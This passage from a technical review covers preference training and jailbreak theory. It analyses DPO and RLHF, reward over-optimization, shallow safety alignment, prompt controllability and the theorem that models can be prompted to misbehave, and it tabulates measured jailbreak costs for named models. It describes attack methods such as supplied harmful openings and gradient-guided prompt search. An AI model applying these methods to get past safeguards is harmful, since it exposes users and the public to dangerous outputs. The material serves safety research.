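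Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A, so DPO raises $\theta$, which is the only way to make A more likely than C. But this also makes B, the best response, less likely. With $\beta=10$, $\theta$ ends up near 0.1, the probability of B falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with the correct reward function would lower $\theta$ instead, and it could never reduce the average reward, because it can always leave $\theta$ unchanged. The drop in reward under DPO depends on which pairs the developers chose to compare, even though every comparison was correct.

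Gopalan and colleagues' analysis is exact only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to its starting point. They propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the reward is less constrained by what the network can express. In their language model tests, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. This supports their diagnosis but doesn't show how much of DPO's error in large models comes from that constraint.

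### Rewards that are almost right

RLHF has a different weakness because its reward model is an estimate. Regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. A small error in the reward model doesn't guarantee small regret, because the error is usually an average over responses that are common in the data.

Suppose one kind of bad response has a reference probability of one in a million. The reward model correctly gives every other response a reward of 0, but it gives the bad response 20 instead of −1. Its average error under the reference policy is only 0.00002. With $\beta=1$, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the bad response's weight by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the resulting policy produces it 99.8% of the time. With $\beta=2$, the policy produces it 2.2% of the time, and with $\beta=4$, 0.015%. A stronger penalty can contain the error, but it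 also limits the improvements that the reward model got right. Gopalan and colleagues describe a related counterexample from 2024, in which a reward function is close to the true one but its policy is far from the reference policy. They add that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output that policy.

In experiments, optimizing a learned reward usually helps at first and then does harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the pattern that Gao and colleagues found in 2023: as the KL divergence $K$ grows, the true reward at first rises like $\sqrt{K}$, then peaks and falls. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a fitted formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which software draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The gain in true reward has the form

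$$a\sqrt{\log n}-b\log n .$$

By this formula, the gain disappears entirely once $\log n$ reaches four times its value at the peak. If the peak comes at 100 samples, this happens at 100 million, so best-of-$n$ sampling over-optimizes slowly as $n$ grows. Nothing comparable slows over-optimization in reinforcement learning. The same review reports that DPO over-optimizes in the same way, sometimes before completing one pass through the training data, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

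The reference policy provides some protection. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), well-tuned training with a KL penalty stayed stable, while training without a reference policy led to severe over-optimization in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Similar divergences did not cause this in a smaller and a larger model, so no single KL limit is safe for all sizes. Another option is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline, though for reinforcement learning in general rather than language models in particular.

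Theory also gives the best possible gain. The optimal policy's average reward exceeds the reference policy's by exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences between them in both directions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses this to predict the gain from samples of the reference policy alone, before any training. For learned rewards, however, the paper assumes that errors average out to zero across reward models. If all the models overrate long or flattering answers, the result doesn't apply.

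*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a more encouraging theorem. If the class of reward models contains the true reward and the best response leads by a clear margin, the chance of choosing a wrong response falls exponentially with the amount of data. This is reassuring for a system that always gives its top answer. But a system that samples can also give other responses, including the 460 harmful ones in a billion, and the right probabilities for those take longer to learn.

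### Safety in the first few words

The clearest sign that safety training may stop short of its ideal is that its effects can be concentrated in the first few output tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern by comparing Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their base models. If someone else supplied the opening of a compliant answer, the chat model tended to continue it, much as the base model would.

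Is this what the theory predicts? The formula for $\pi^*$ can be rewritten one token at a time:

$$\pi^*(y_t|x,y_{<t})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, $y_{\le t}$ also includes the next token, and $V$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's possible completions. If the opening words fully determine the reward, $V$ stays constant after them, so the ideal policy is identical to the reference policy from that point on.

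*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that the training pressure on a token equals the covariance between the expected harm once that token is known and the direction that makes the token more likely. This pressure is exactly zero after the point where harm is settled, which Young calls the harm horizon. Young concludes that shallow safety is the optimal solution to the standard objective, so better optimization or more data would not help.

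That conclusion depends heavily on harm being settled exactly. Suppose the reference policy turns back from a harmful opening in 1% of cases, and the reward scores those responses as harmless, with a gap of $10\beta$ as before. The formula then gives an ideal policy that turns back in 99.6% of cases. The true optimum here is therefore deep, and a model that continues the harmful answer has not reached it.

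Young's covariance formula helps explain why preference training might not reach the policy its theory describes. If a partly trained model begins a harmful answer once in 1,000 responses and turns back from 1% of those, the pressure to turn back is about 100 times weaker than the pressure on the opening. As the model gets better at avoiding harmful openings, it has fewer chances to learn to recover from them. Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to turn back, measured on harmful openings that someone else supplies. In the idealized solution, a penalty of weight 5 raises the chance of turning back from 1% to 60%, but if the base model's chance is one in a million, the same penalty raises it to only 0.015%.

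*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. After a few words of refusal, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so the later tokens add little training signal. The paper's theorem assumes that each later token has a probability close to 1, but in measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability levelled off at around 0.5. At that value, the theorem's bound no longer limits the training signal, and the paper describes the measurements as evidence for a softer version of the assumption. The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it for these models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) also finds that the training signal weakens over the course of the response, and describes the result as unfinished learning.

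Other training methods produce deeper changes, which suggests that shallowness is not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models with DPO in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text averaged 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 under standard DPO, and the models also resisted supplied openings better. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, found a large difference from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts and very little difference on general prompts.

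A large difference late in a response does not prove that safety is deep, though. All positions share the same weights, so changing the opening also disturbs later tokens, and Young shows that beyond the harm horizon these side effects are unrelated to harm. It is more informative to measure, at several points in the response, how often a model turns back from a harmful opening. Some old behaviour may survive even deep training. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a small Qwen model learned from the reasoning of a larger one, and its unsafe responses stayed measurably closer to the original model than its safe ones did.

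## How far can a prompt steer a model?

Preference training can make a harmful response rare without removing it, so it matters whether some prompt can make that response likely again. Researchers who study prompt universality ask whether one fixed model can compute every function in some class, given the right prompt for each. Those who study controllability ask which outputs they can get a given model to produce with permitted inputs.

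### Programs and tables in the prompt

In Yun and colleagues' universality theorem, the network can change with the function. Qiu and colleagues instead use one fixed transformer that runs its prompt as a program. This transformer achieves nearly the same complexity bounds as transformers of unlimited size, so fixing the network loses little efficiency. The prompt's length depends on the function but not on the input that follows.

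Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved a version for continuous functions and softmax attention. Their prompt is a prefix, a list of vectors placed before the input. Each prefix vector contains a location $a_k$ and a value $b_k$. For an input vector $x$ of length one, a single attention head computes

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\lambda\,x\cdot a_k}\,b_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\lambda\,x\cdot a_k}} .$$

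Locations close to $x$ get the most weight, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the weight fall off faster with distance. To imitate a function $f$, we spread the locations $a_k$ over all possible inputs and set $b_k=f(a_k)$. The prefix is then a table of values of $f$, and the head interpolates between them.

Petrov and colleagues chose the weights by hand, although the title calls the model "pretrained". The attention head compares the input only with the location part of each prefix vector and reads out only the value part. A very large negative score stops the input from attending to itself. In *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) considers it highly unlikely that training on real data would produce the full construction for sequences, and leaves open whether gradient descent can produce a universal model. The proofs also do not account for rounding or normalization.

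The required prefix can be extremely long. For functions on an $m$-dimensional sphere, with $m$ at least 8 and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the bound on the number of prefix vectors grows like $\varepsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$. At $m=8$ the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by more than $10^{113}$. This bound may be far from tight. For hand-built recurrent networks, Petrov obtains a length that grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$ for inputs with $d$ entries, so halving the error when $d=8$ multiplies the length by 256. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives a length of order $\varepsilon^{-p/(2\beta)}$, where $\beta$ is larger for smoother functions, which therefore need shorter prompts. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives a construction in which greater accuracy requires a deeper network instead of a longer prompt. It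 also describes weaker transformers on which prompt tuning fails.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that, with probability one, a one-layer softmax network with random, untrained weights can be prompted to approximate any function in a broad class. Hsu and Lai find each prompt vector by solving linear equations that make the network's attention scores match those an interpolation formula needs. If the function changes at a bounded rate over a $d$-dimensional domain, the squared error shrinks roughly like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ for $n$ prompt vectors. Halving the squared error in eight dimensions therefore takes about 32 times as many vectors.

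Hsu and Lai's theorem makes prompt universality more general but less alarming. A random network has learned nothing, so anything it gets right comes from the prompt, and whoever writes the prompt must already have the answers. An attacker who wanted weapon instructions from such a network would have to put them in the prompt. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past a model's safety training, is dangerous because a short text can draw out knowledge the attacker doesn't have. Universality proofs don't show that such prompts exist.

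### Vectors and typed tokens

Chatbot users type tokens, each of which stands for one of a fixed set of vectors, so they cannot enter arbitrary vectors. Under greedy decoding, each one-token prompt produces a single output, so LLaMA-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows at most 32,000 different outputs. When Petrov replaced the typed token with a freely chosen vector, an incomplete search found 46,812 different ten-token outputs. Since most lists of vectors match no typed prompt, a proof that some list produces a given output doesn't show that a typed prompt would, but a proof that no list can produce it also rules out typed prompts. The universality results therefore apply more to people who have downloaded a model's weights, and can insert vectors directly, than to users of a hosted chatbot.

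The number of possible prompts also limits what typed prompts can do, whatever the model. Suppose a prompt must determine the model's one-token reply to every possible one-token question. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign replies but only about $V^k$ prompts of up to $k$ tokens. Some assignments therefore need a prompt of at least $V$ tokens, which is 32,000 for LLaMA-7B. An assignment with a simple pattern, such as "repeat the question", may need only a few tokens.

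### What a prefix leaves unchanged

For a model whose weights nobody designed for the purpose, Petrov proves a limit on each attention head. Suppose a single prefix vector $s$ takes a share $a$ of the attention at some position. The attention on every other token then shrinks by the same factor, $1-a$, and the head's output changes from $y$ to

$$a\,W_V s+(1-a)\,y,$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values. If the head gave two words 60% and 30% of its attention and the prefix takes half, the words keep 30% and 15%. The prefix pushes the output in a fixed direction, but it cannot make this head prefer the second word. The changed output can alter attention in later layers, so this is a limit on one layer and not on a whole network.

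In small experiments, tuning a prefix could select or combine skills a model had learned in pretraining, but it failed to teach new tasks. A one-layer transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order got 91% of lists right. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning a prefix gave 0%. When pretraining had mixed four tasks equally, a prefix could select any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a 40-layer model, a prefix combined two skills from pretraining, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but reached only 1% on an unfamiliar task, counting how often each number in a list occurs.

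Petrov infers that successful jailbreaks draw on skills that safety training has hidden rather than removed. That fits the experiments, but the models were tiny. A large model has so many skills that few harmful tasks may be new to it. The limit on attention applies only to prompts that come before the content. Petrov leaves open whether prompts placed afterwards can do more. This matters for chatbots because a user's message usually comes after the developer's system prompt.

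### Three definitions of control

In control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, an output is reachable if some permitted input produces it. A system is controllable if the desired outputs are reachable from every starting state. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023), *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) and *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapt these ideas to language models in different ways.

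| | Soatto and colleagues | Bhargava and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A meaning, defined as a class of equivalent sentences | An exact string of tokens | A category or range of a measured property, such as formality |
| Permitted inputs | Meaningful text | Any tokens, up to a chosen length | Inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution |
| Success | Almost certain arrival in finite time | Greedy decoding produces the target immediately | The target comes up often enough by a chosen turn |

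Softmax sampling gives every sentence some probability, so a model can reach any meaning by chance. Soatto and colleagues therefore define a stronger form of controllability, which requires the model to reach the target almost certainly. They conclude that a well-trained chatbot meets this requirement within the space of meanings, given enough time and memory. However, they set no limit on the time, so the conversation could take a billion turns.

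Bhargava and colleagues object that the restriction to meaningful text makes the theory hard to use. The objection matters for security because automated attacks can use gibberish. But treating meanings as targets also has some merit, because a dangerous instruction is just as dangerous when reworded, and a definition based on exact strings counts each wording separately.

The reachable set in Bhargava and colleagues' definition contains every output that some prompt can produce from a given text. Full controllability would require every output to be reachable from every text. No model can meet this standard with prompts of limited length, because greedy decoding gives one continuation per prompt, and there are more eleven-token outputs than prompts of up to ten tokens. They therefore define a statistical version. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset of texts $x_0$ and target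 outputs $y$ if

$$\Pr\big[y\notin R^k(x_0)\big]\le\epsilon,$$

where $R^k(x_0)$ is the set of outputs reachable with prompts of at most $k$ tokens.

### A limit for one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs are out of reach for a single attention layer with given weights. The layer receives $m$ vectors that the person steering it cannot change, and $k$ control vectors that this person chooses freely, up to a maximum length $M_u$. Without the control vectors, the output at position $i$ has a component perpendicular to the desired output. Let $r_i$ be the length of that component. The control vectors have to cancel it, but their influence is limited. The self-attention control theorem states that no choice of $k$ control vectors succeeds if, at any position,

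$$r_i>k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\text{key}}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt d},\qquad g_i=\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{s_{i,j}} .$$

Here $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_{\text{key}}$ and $\sigma_v$ are the largest factors by which the query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector. $M_x$ is the length of the longest fixed vector, $d$ is the number of entries in a key, $s_{i,j}$ are the attention scores among the fixed vectors, and $\alpha$ is the highest score a control vector could get.

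These numbers can be calculated from real weights, but the theorem seldom rules much out. Suppose the control vectors can have norms as large as those of the fixed ones, so that $M_u=M_x$. Then $r_i$ is at most $\sigma_v M_u$, because the output is a weighted average of values, and $g_i$ is at most $m\,e^{\alpha}$. The inequality can therefore hold only if $k$ is smaller than $m$, so the theorem excludes nothing once the prompt has as many tokens as the text.

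The theorem also leaves out the feed-forward network, all later layers and the step from vectors to tokens. It covers one pass through one layer, whereas a chatbot's reply takes many passes, each depending on the tokens already written. Bhargava and colleagues describe analysing several layers as an open problem. The theorem therefore cannot show that a complete model resists a prompt.

### Searching for prompts

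Bhargava and colleagues tested how well short prompts can steer complete models. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and chose a target token for each. An algorithm then searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, made the target the model's most likely next token.

| Target token | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
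|---|---|---|---|
| The actual next token in Wikitext | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first row is based on 5,000 passages for each smaller model and 500 for Falcon-40B. The second is based on only 25 passages for each smaller model and 10 for Falcon-40B, with 75 targets per passage.

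The most important result for safety is that a token's original probability was a poor guide to how long a prompt was needed to make it the most likely next token. Prompts of four tokens or fewer did this for some of the least likely tokens. Training that makes a response improbable under ordinary prompts may therefore do little to prevent other prompts from producing it. However, the experiment tested single tokens from plain pretrained models, so it doesn't show how easily a prompt can produce a long harmful answer from a model trained to refuse.

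The percentages are lower bounds, because a success proves that a target is reachable, but a failure may only mean that the search missed a prompt that works. For prompts of up to three tokens, the algorithm built the prompt backwards, trying every vocabulary token in front and keeping the best. For longer prompts it used greedy coordinate gradient, which starts from random tokens and uses gradients to pick promising replacements. Other researchers had used this method to find jailbreaks. At ten tokens it tested about 26,000 of the roughly $10^{48}$ prompts that Falcon's vocabulary allows. The 54% of targets in the third row that Falcon-7B never produced could therefore include many reachable ones.

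### Sampling instead of searching

Cheng and colleagues estimate reachable sets by random sampling, which gives a guarantee that search lacks. They treat a dialogue as a control process in which a user and a model take turns and software measures some property of each response. The tester divides the possible measurements into $N$ ranges, runs $m$ independent dialogues with random inputs, and records which ranges the measurements fall into.

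If a range comes up with probability at least $p$, the chance that $m$ dialogues all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any of up to $N$ such ranges is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, the tester needs

$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

Suppose a formality score runs from 0 to 1 and is split into ten ranges. After 528 dialogues, a tester can be 95% confident of having seen every range that the score has at least a 1% chance of falling in. The formula behind this number works for any model, including one the tester can only use through a chat window.

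A second theorem covers control from different starting texts. The tester estimates the reachable set for each of many random starting texts and keeps the ranges that all the sets share. To find what is reachable from at least 90% of starting texts, with both the permitted error and the failure probability set to 0.05, the tester needs 57 starting texts. The chance that at least one estimate is wrong grows with the number of estimates, so each of the 57 needs more dialogues than a single estimate would. With 917 dialogues per starting text, or about 52,000 in total, the overall confidence is about 90%.

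In the main experiment, a simulated user asked for a story with a random level of formality and then told the model whether the result was too formal or too informal. With a plain request, none of SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B was fully controllable within five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target even though the feedback included the requested and actual formality scores.

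A model that can reach every level may still not deliver the level requested. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones covered more of the range. But after one plain request, the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, while random scores would miss by 0.33. Results varied widely between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for an odd or even number or for a text of a given length. Cheng and colleagues also asked image models for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, and the best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.5 objects. The image models had more trouble placing an object in a given part of the picture, and prompts could not control colour saturation.

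### Why random inputs say little about attackers

The guarantee assumes almost nothing about the model, but it depends on how the tester draws the inputs. Cheng and colleagues warn that it doesn't carry over to another input distribution. In the formality test, for example, the same models reached more levels when the request included examples. The paper describes a target missing from the estimated set as unreachable with high confidence, meaning that inputs from the chosen distribution reach it with probability below $p$.

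Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into two classes, safe and unsafe. For $p=0.01$ and 95% confidence, the formula then requires 368 dialogues. If none contains an unsafe response, the tester can conclude that such responses occur in fewer than 1% of similar dialogues. A service with a million similar dialogues a day could still produce unsafe responses in almost 10,000 of them.

Attackers choose their prompts rather than drawing them at random from the tester's distribution. If one prompt in a billion causes a harmful response, 368 random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can search for it by improving a prompt step by step, as greedy coordinate gradient does. Testers could sample from known attacks instead, but the guarantee would then cover only those kinds of attack, not new kinds invented later.

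### Control for the operator and for the attacker

Controllability can help or harm safety, because a model that is easy for its operator to direct is also easy for an attacker to misdirect. Soatto and colleagues conclude that a skilled adversary could steer a controllable chatbot towards any state, but that its designer can also change the sampling process so that the chatbot turns away before it reaches an undesirable one. The wider range of the larger Qwen models helps an operator who wants formal prose. It would also help an attacker if the trend extends to harmful properties, which the experiment didn't test.

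An operator has to write one system prompt that works for conversations nobody has seen yet, while an attacker can tailor a prompt to a single situation. Bhargava and colleagues placed their prompts first, where a system prompt would go, but optimized each one for a single passage. Their success rates are therefore better evidence of what an attacker could do than of how well an operator can steer.

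An attacker needs only one working prompt to prove that a model is vulnerable, and search can find it. To show that no user can bring about a harmful output, a developer needs an upper bound on the reachable set that covers every permitted input. The self-attention control theorem gives a bound of this kind, but only for one layer and short prompts.

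## Do theorems show that every model can be made to misbehave?

A search for prompts can expose weaknesses only in the models it tests. Using their Behavior Expectation Bounds framework, Wolf and colleagues prove that every model meeting certain conditions can be prompted to misbehave. The theorem doesn't establish whether today's models meet those conditions or how hard it is to find such a prompt.

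### Two authors behind one text

The framework assumes that every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It defines a model's behaviour after a prompt as the average score of the next sentence the model would write. If that sentence scores −1 in 1% of cases and +1 in the rest, the model's behaviour is 0.98.

The framework then splits the probability that the model gives to any text $s$ into two parts:

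$$P(s)=\alpha\,P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(s).$$

We can picture two authors. A biased coin picks the bad author, $P_-$, with probability $\alpha$ and the good author, $P_+$, otherwise, and the chosen author writes the whole text. Anyone who reads the opening can update their guess about who is writing. If $w$ is the probability of the bad author after a prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

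The model's next sentence comes from the bad author with probability $w$. A prompt that the bad author is far more likely than the good author to write therefore pushes the model towards bad behaviour.

The theorem needs two conditions. The first, distinguishability, requires each further sentence the bad author writes to raise the logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ by more than some fixed $\beta$ on average, however long the text already is. This logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The second is that the bad author stays bad after every possible prompt, meaning that its average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$.

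The proof follows quickly. Over all the texts of $n$ sentences that the bad author might write, the log ratio averages more than $\beta n$, so at least one text must exceed $\beta n$. With that text as the prompt, the odds of the bad author are at least $e^{\beta n}$ times what they were at the start. For large enough $n$ they pass any level, and the model then behaves almost exactly like the bad author. To bring the model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, it is enough to use

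$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences.

Suppose the bad author starts with a weight of one in a million and each sentence supplies 0.5 nats of evidence for it. Reaching even odds takes $\log(10^6)$, or 13.8 nats, which is about 28 sentences. Its weight is 0.015% after 10 sentences, 2.2% after 20, 55% after 28 and 98% after 36. If safety training cut the initial weight by a factor of a thousand, the prompt would need only about 14 more sentences.

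Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some common defences. If software draws 100 responses and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker's prompt in this example must be about nine sentences longer. A protective system prompt also helps, but under somewhat stronger assumptions the attacker can overcome it with a prompt proportional to its length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good author, so the user has to write more in total.

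### Do real models meet the conditions?

Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture in many ways, so requiring a split into two parts doesn't by itself exclude any model. The second condition is much more demanding. Suppose a model has at least a 1% chance of permanently turning back at every sentence of a harmful text. The chance that it never turns back within $n$ sentences is at most $0.99^n$, which shrinks to zero. A component that never turned back would keep this chance at $\alpha$ or above, so the model can't contain one. A component that does turn back isn't bad afterwards, so the theorem doesn't cover this model. But the model could still have a 99% chance of continuing the harmful text at each sentence, so failing the theorem's conditions is no evidence of safety.

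Wolf and colleagues show that the distinguishability assumption can be weakened a little, so that the evidence per sentence may shrink as the prompt grows, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. If it fell as the inverse square root of the number of sentences, the example would need roughly 200 sentences instead of 28. But if each sentence supplied half as much evidence as the one before, the total would never exceed one nat, and a bad author's weight that started at one in a million would never rise above about three in a million.

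The assumption that prompts can be arbitrarily long matters little here. At 25 tokens per sentence, 28 sentences take up 700 tokens and 200 sentences take up 5,000, and even 5,000 tokens is a small part of a modern context window.

Wolf and colleagues measured Llama-2-13B-chat to see whether real values are in this range. Nobody can extract a true component from a model, so as a stand-in they used a copy fine-tuned on statements that show the undesired side of a trait such as agreeableness. The two models differed by about 20 nats per sentence, 40 times the figure in the example. Prompts built as in the proof shifted the chat model towards the undesired behaviour after about three sentences, and a protective system prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence. When they started from the pretrained model instead, the difference between the two models was only a fifth as large. They conjecture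 that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and so easier to single out with a prompt.

These measurements show that the mechanism can work in a real model. However, they were made on statements of attitude from one older family of models, and nobody checked that the stand-in stays bad after every prompt. We can't tell from them how a current model would respond to requests for dangerous technical help.

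### Is the model really updating like a Bayesian?

The picture of two authors resembles a popular account of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In this account, the model approximates Bayesian inference about which task it faces.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the account into a formula for how a model's predictions change as examples accumulate. On GPT-2 models, the formula fitted as well as existing scaling laws. On instruction-tuned models, it accurately predicted when examples in the prompt would bring back behaviour that training had suppressed. This is the best evidence that misbehaviour grows with context length in the way the theorem suggests. However, the formula includes a term for learning efficiency, which an exact Bayesian learner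 would not need. A model that used only a fifth of the evidence in each sentence would need 138 sentences in the example instead of 28.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. It tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model has seen 20 coin flips and gives heads a 60% chance. If it invents ten more flips and predicts again, its average prediction over many such continuations should still be 60%, because invented flips contain no new information about the coin. In three experiments, language models violated this property, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should have.

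The theorem's formula for the odds still holds despite this result. A model that writes one token at a time assigns a probability to every complete text, and the formula follows from any such assignment by plain algebra, whether or not the model handles coin flips sensibly. But Falck and colleagues' result does undermine the use of the formula for forecasting. If the model doesn't treat similar examples as equal pieces of evidence, nobody can measure $\beta$ on short prompts and rely on it for long ones.

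### A prompt that exists and a prompt that someone finds

The theorem limits the length of the prompt but not the work of finding it, just as a 28-character password is short but can still be hard to guess. Wolf and colleagues partly close this gap by proving that most long enough texts written by the bad author will work. With the values they measured for Llama 2, about five sentences would be enough for nine in ten of these texts to work.

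But this makes the search easy only for someone who has the bad author or a good stand-in for it. Making a stand-in usually takes access to the model's weights, and people with that access have little need for a clever prompt because they can easily remove the refusals directly. An attacker with only a chat window must search by trial and error.

Repeated trials do pay off. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a regularity that researchers found in 2024 when they made many jailbreak attempts against models that handle images as well as text. If $A(k)$ is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, then

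$$-\log A(k)\approx c\,k^{-b}$$

for some positive constants $b$ and $c$. To illustrate, take $b=0.5$ and a success rate of 1% for single attempts. The formula then gives 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 10,000.

If every request had the same fixed chance of success per attempt, the share of requests that still fail would shrink exponentially, much faster than a power law. A power law arises when that chance varies widely between requests and some are very resistant. The average success rate can therefore rise steadily while the requests that developers guard most closely keep failing.

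The calculation also assumes that nobody interrupts the attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a monitor gives each failure a 1% chance of getting the account banned. A patient attacker who would eventually succeed without the monitor now has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban. A new account gives the attacker another chance, so the protection depends on how hard new accounts are to get.

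### Measured effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests safeguards by attacking them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI staff found a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across a range of harmful requests) in every system they tested. Results from 2026 are more mixed. The Decoder reported another success by AISI, while SC Media reported that participants in a public bounty programme for Claude Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking four models.

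| System | Misuse tested | Effort | Universal jailbreak found? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes of expert time | Yes | AISI |
| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological | Over 7 hours of expert time | Yes | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Yes | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No, but two for specific tasks | SC Media |
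| Grok 4.5 | Several kinds | $58 | Yes | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Several kinds | Under $300 | Yes | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Several kinds | Over $14,000 (estimate) | No | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |

The hours are hard to compare because participants in a public bounty are not AISI specialists, and many of them probably tried similar ideas. If every bounty hour had been equally productive, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than 330 hours on average. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's six-hour success, and AISI couldn't verify how well the final version held up.

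The dollar figures are comparable because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who could learn from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates the cost of finding the first jailbreak rather than the average cost per jailbreak, because a real attacker needs only one and many of those found are minor variants of each other. In a check against human labels, the automatic grader missed 21 of 85 successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that model may be even cheaper to break than the table suggests.

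A single model can also be better protected against some harms than others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team lead describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack and attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into defences.

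Much of that work goes into parts of the system that the theorem leaves out. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests, compared with 91.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, but the contrast suggests that the classifiers around the model stopped a good deal of what the model itself would have allowed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak as of September 1, 2026, but acknowledges that the model's classifiers block some harmless uses.

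### Unsafe, or merely expensive to break?

Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which makes a behaviour rarer without removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts. Preference training is an example, since its ideal solution changes the probabilities of the reference policy's outputs but never reduces any of them to zero. If "safe" means that no prompt can elicit the behaviour, their conclusion follows for every model that meets their conditions. AISI has found a jailbreak in every system it has tested, as one would expect if the conclusion held more widely.

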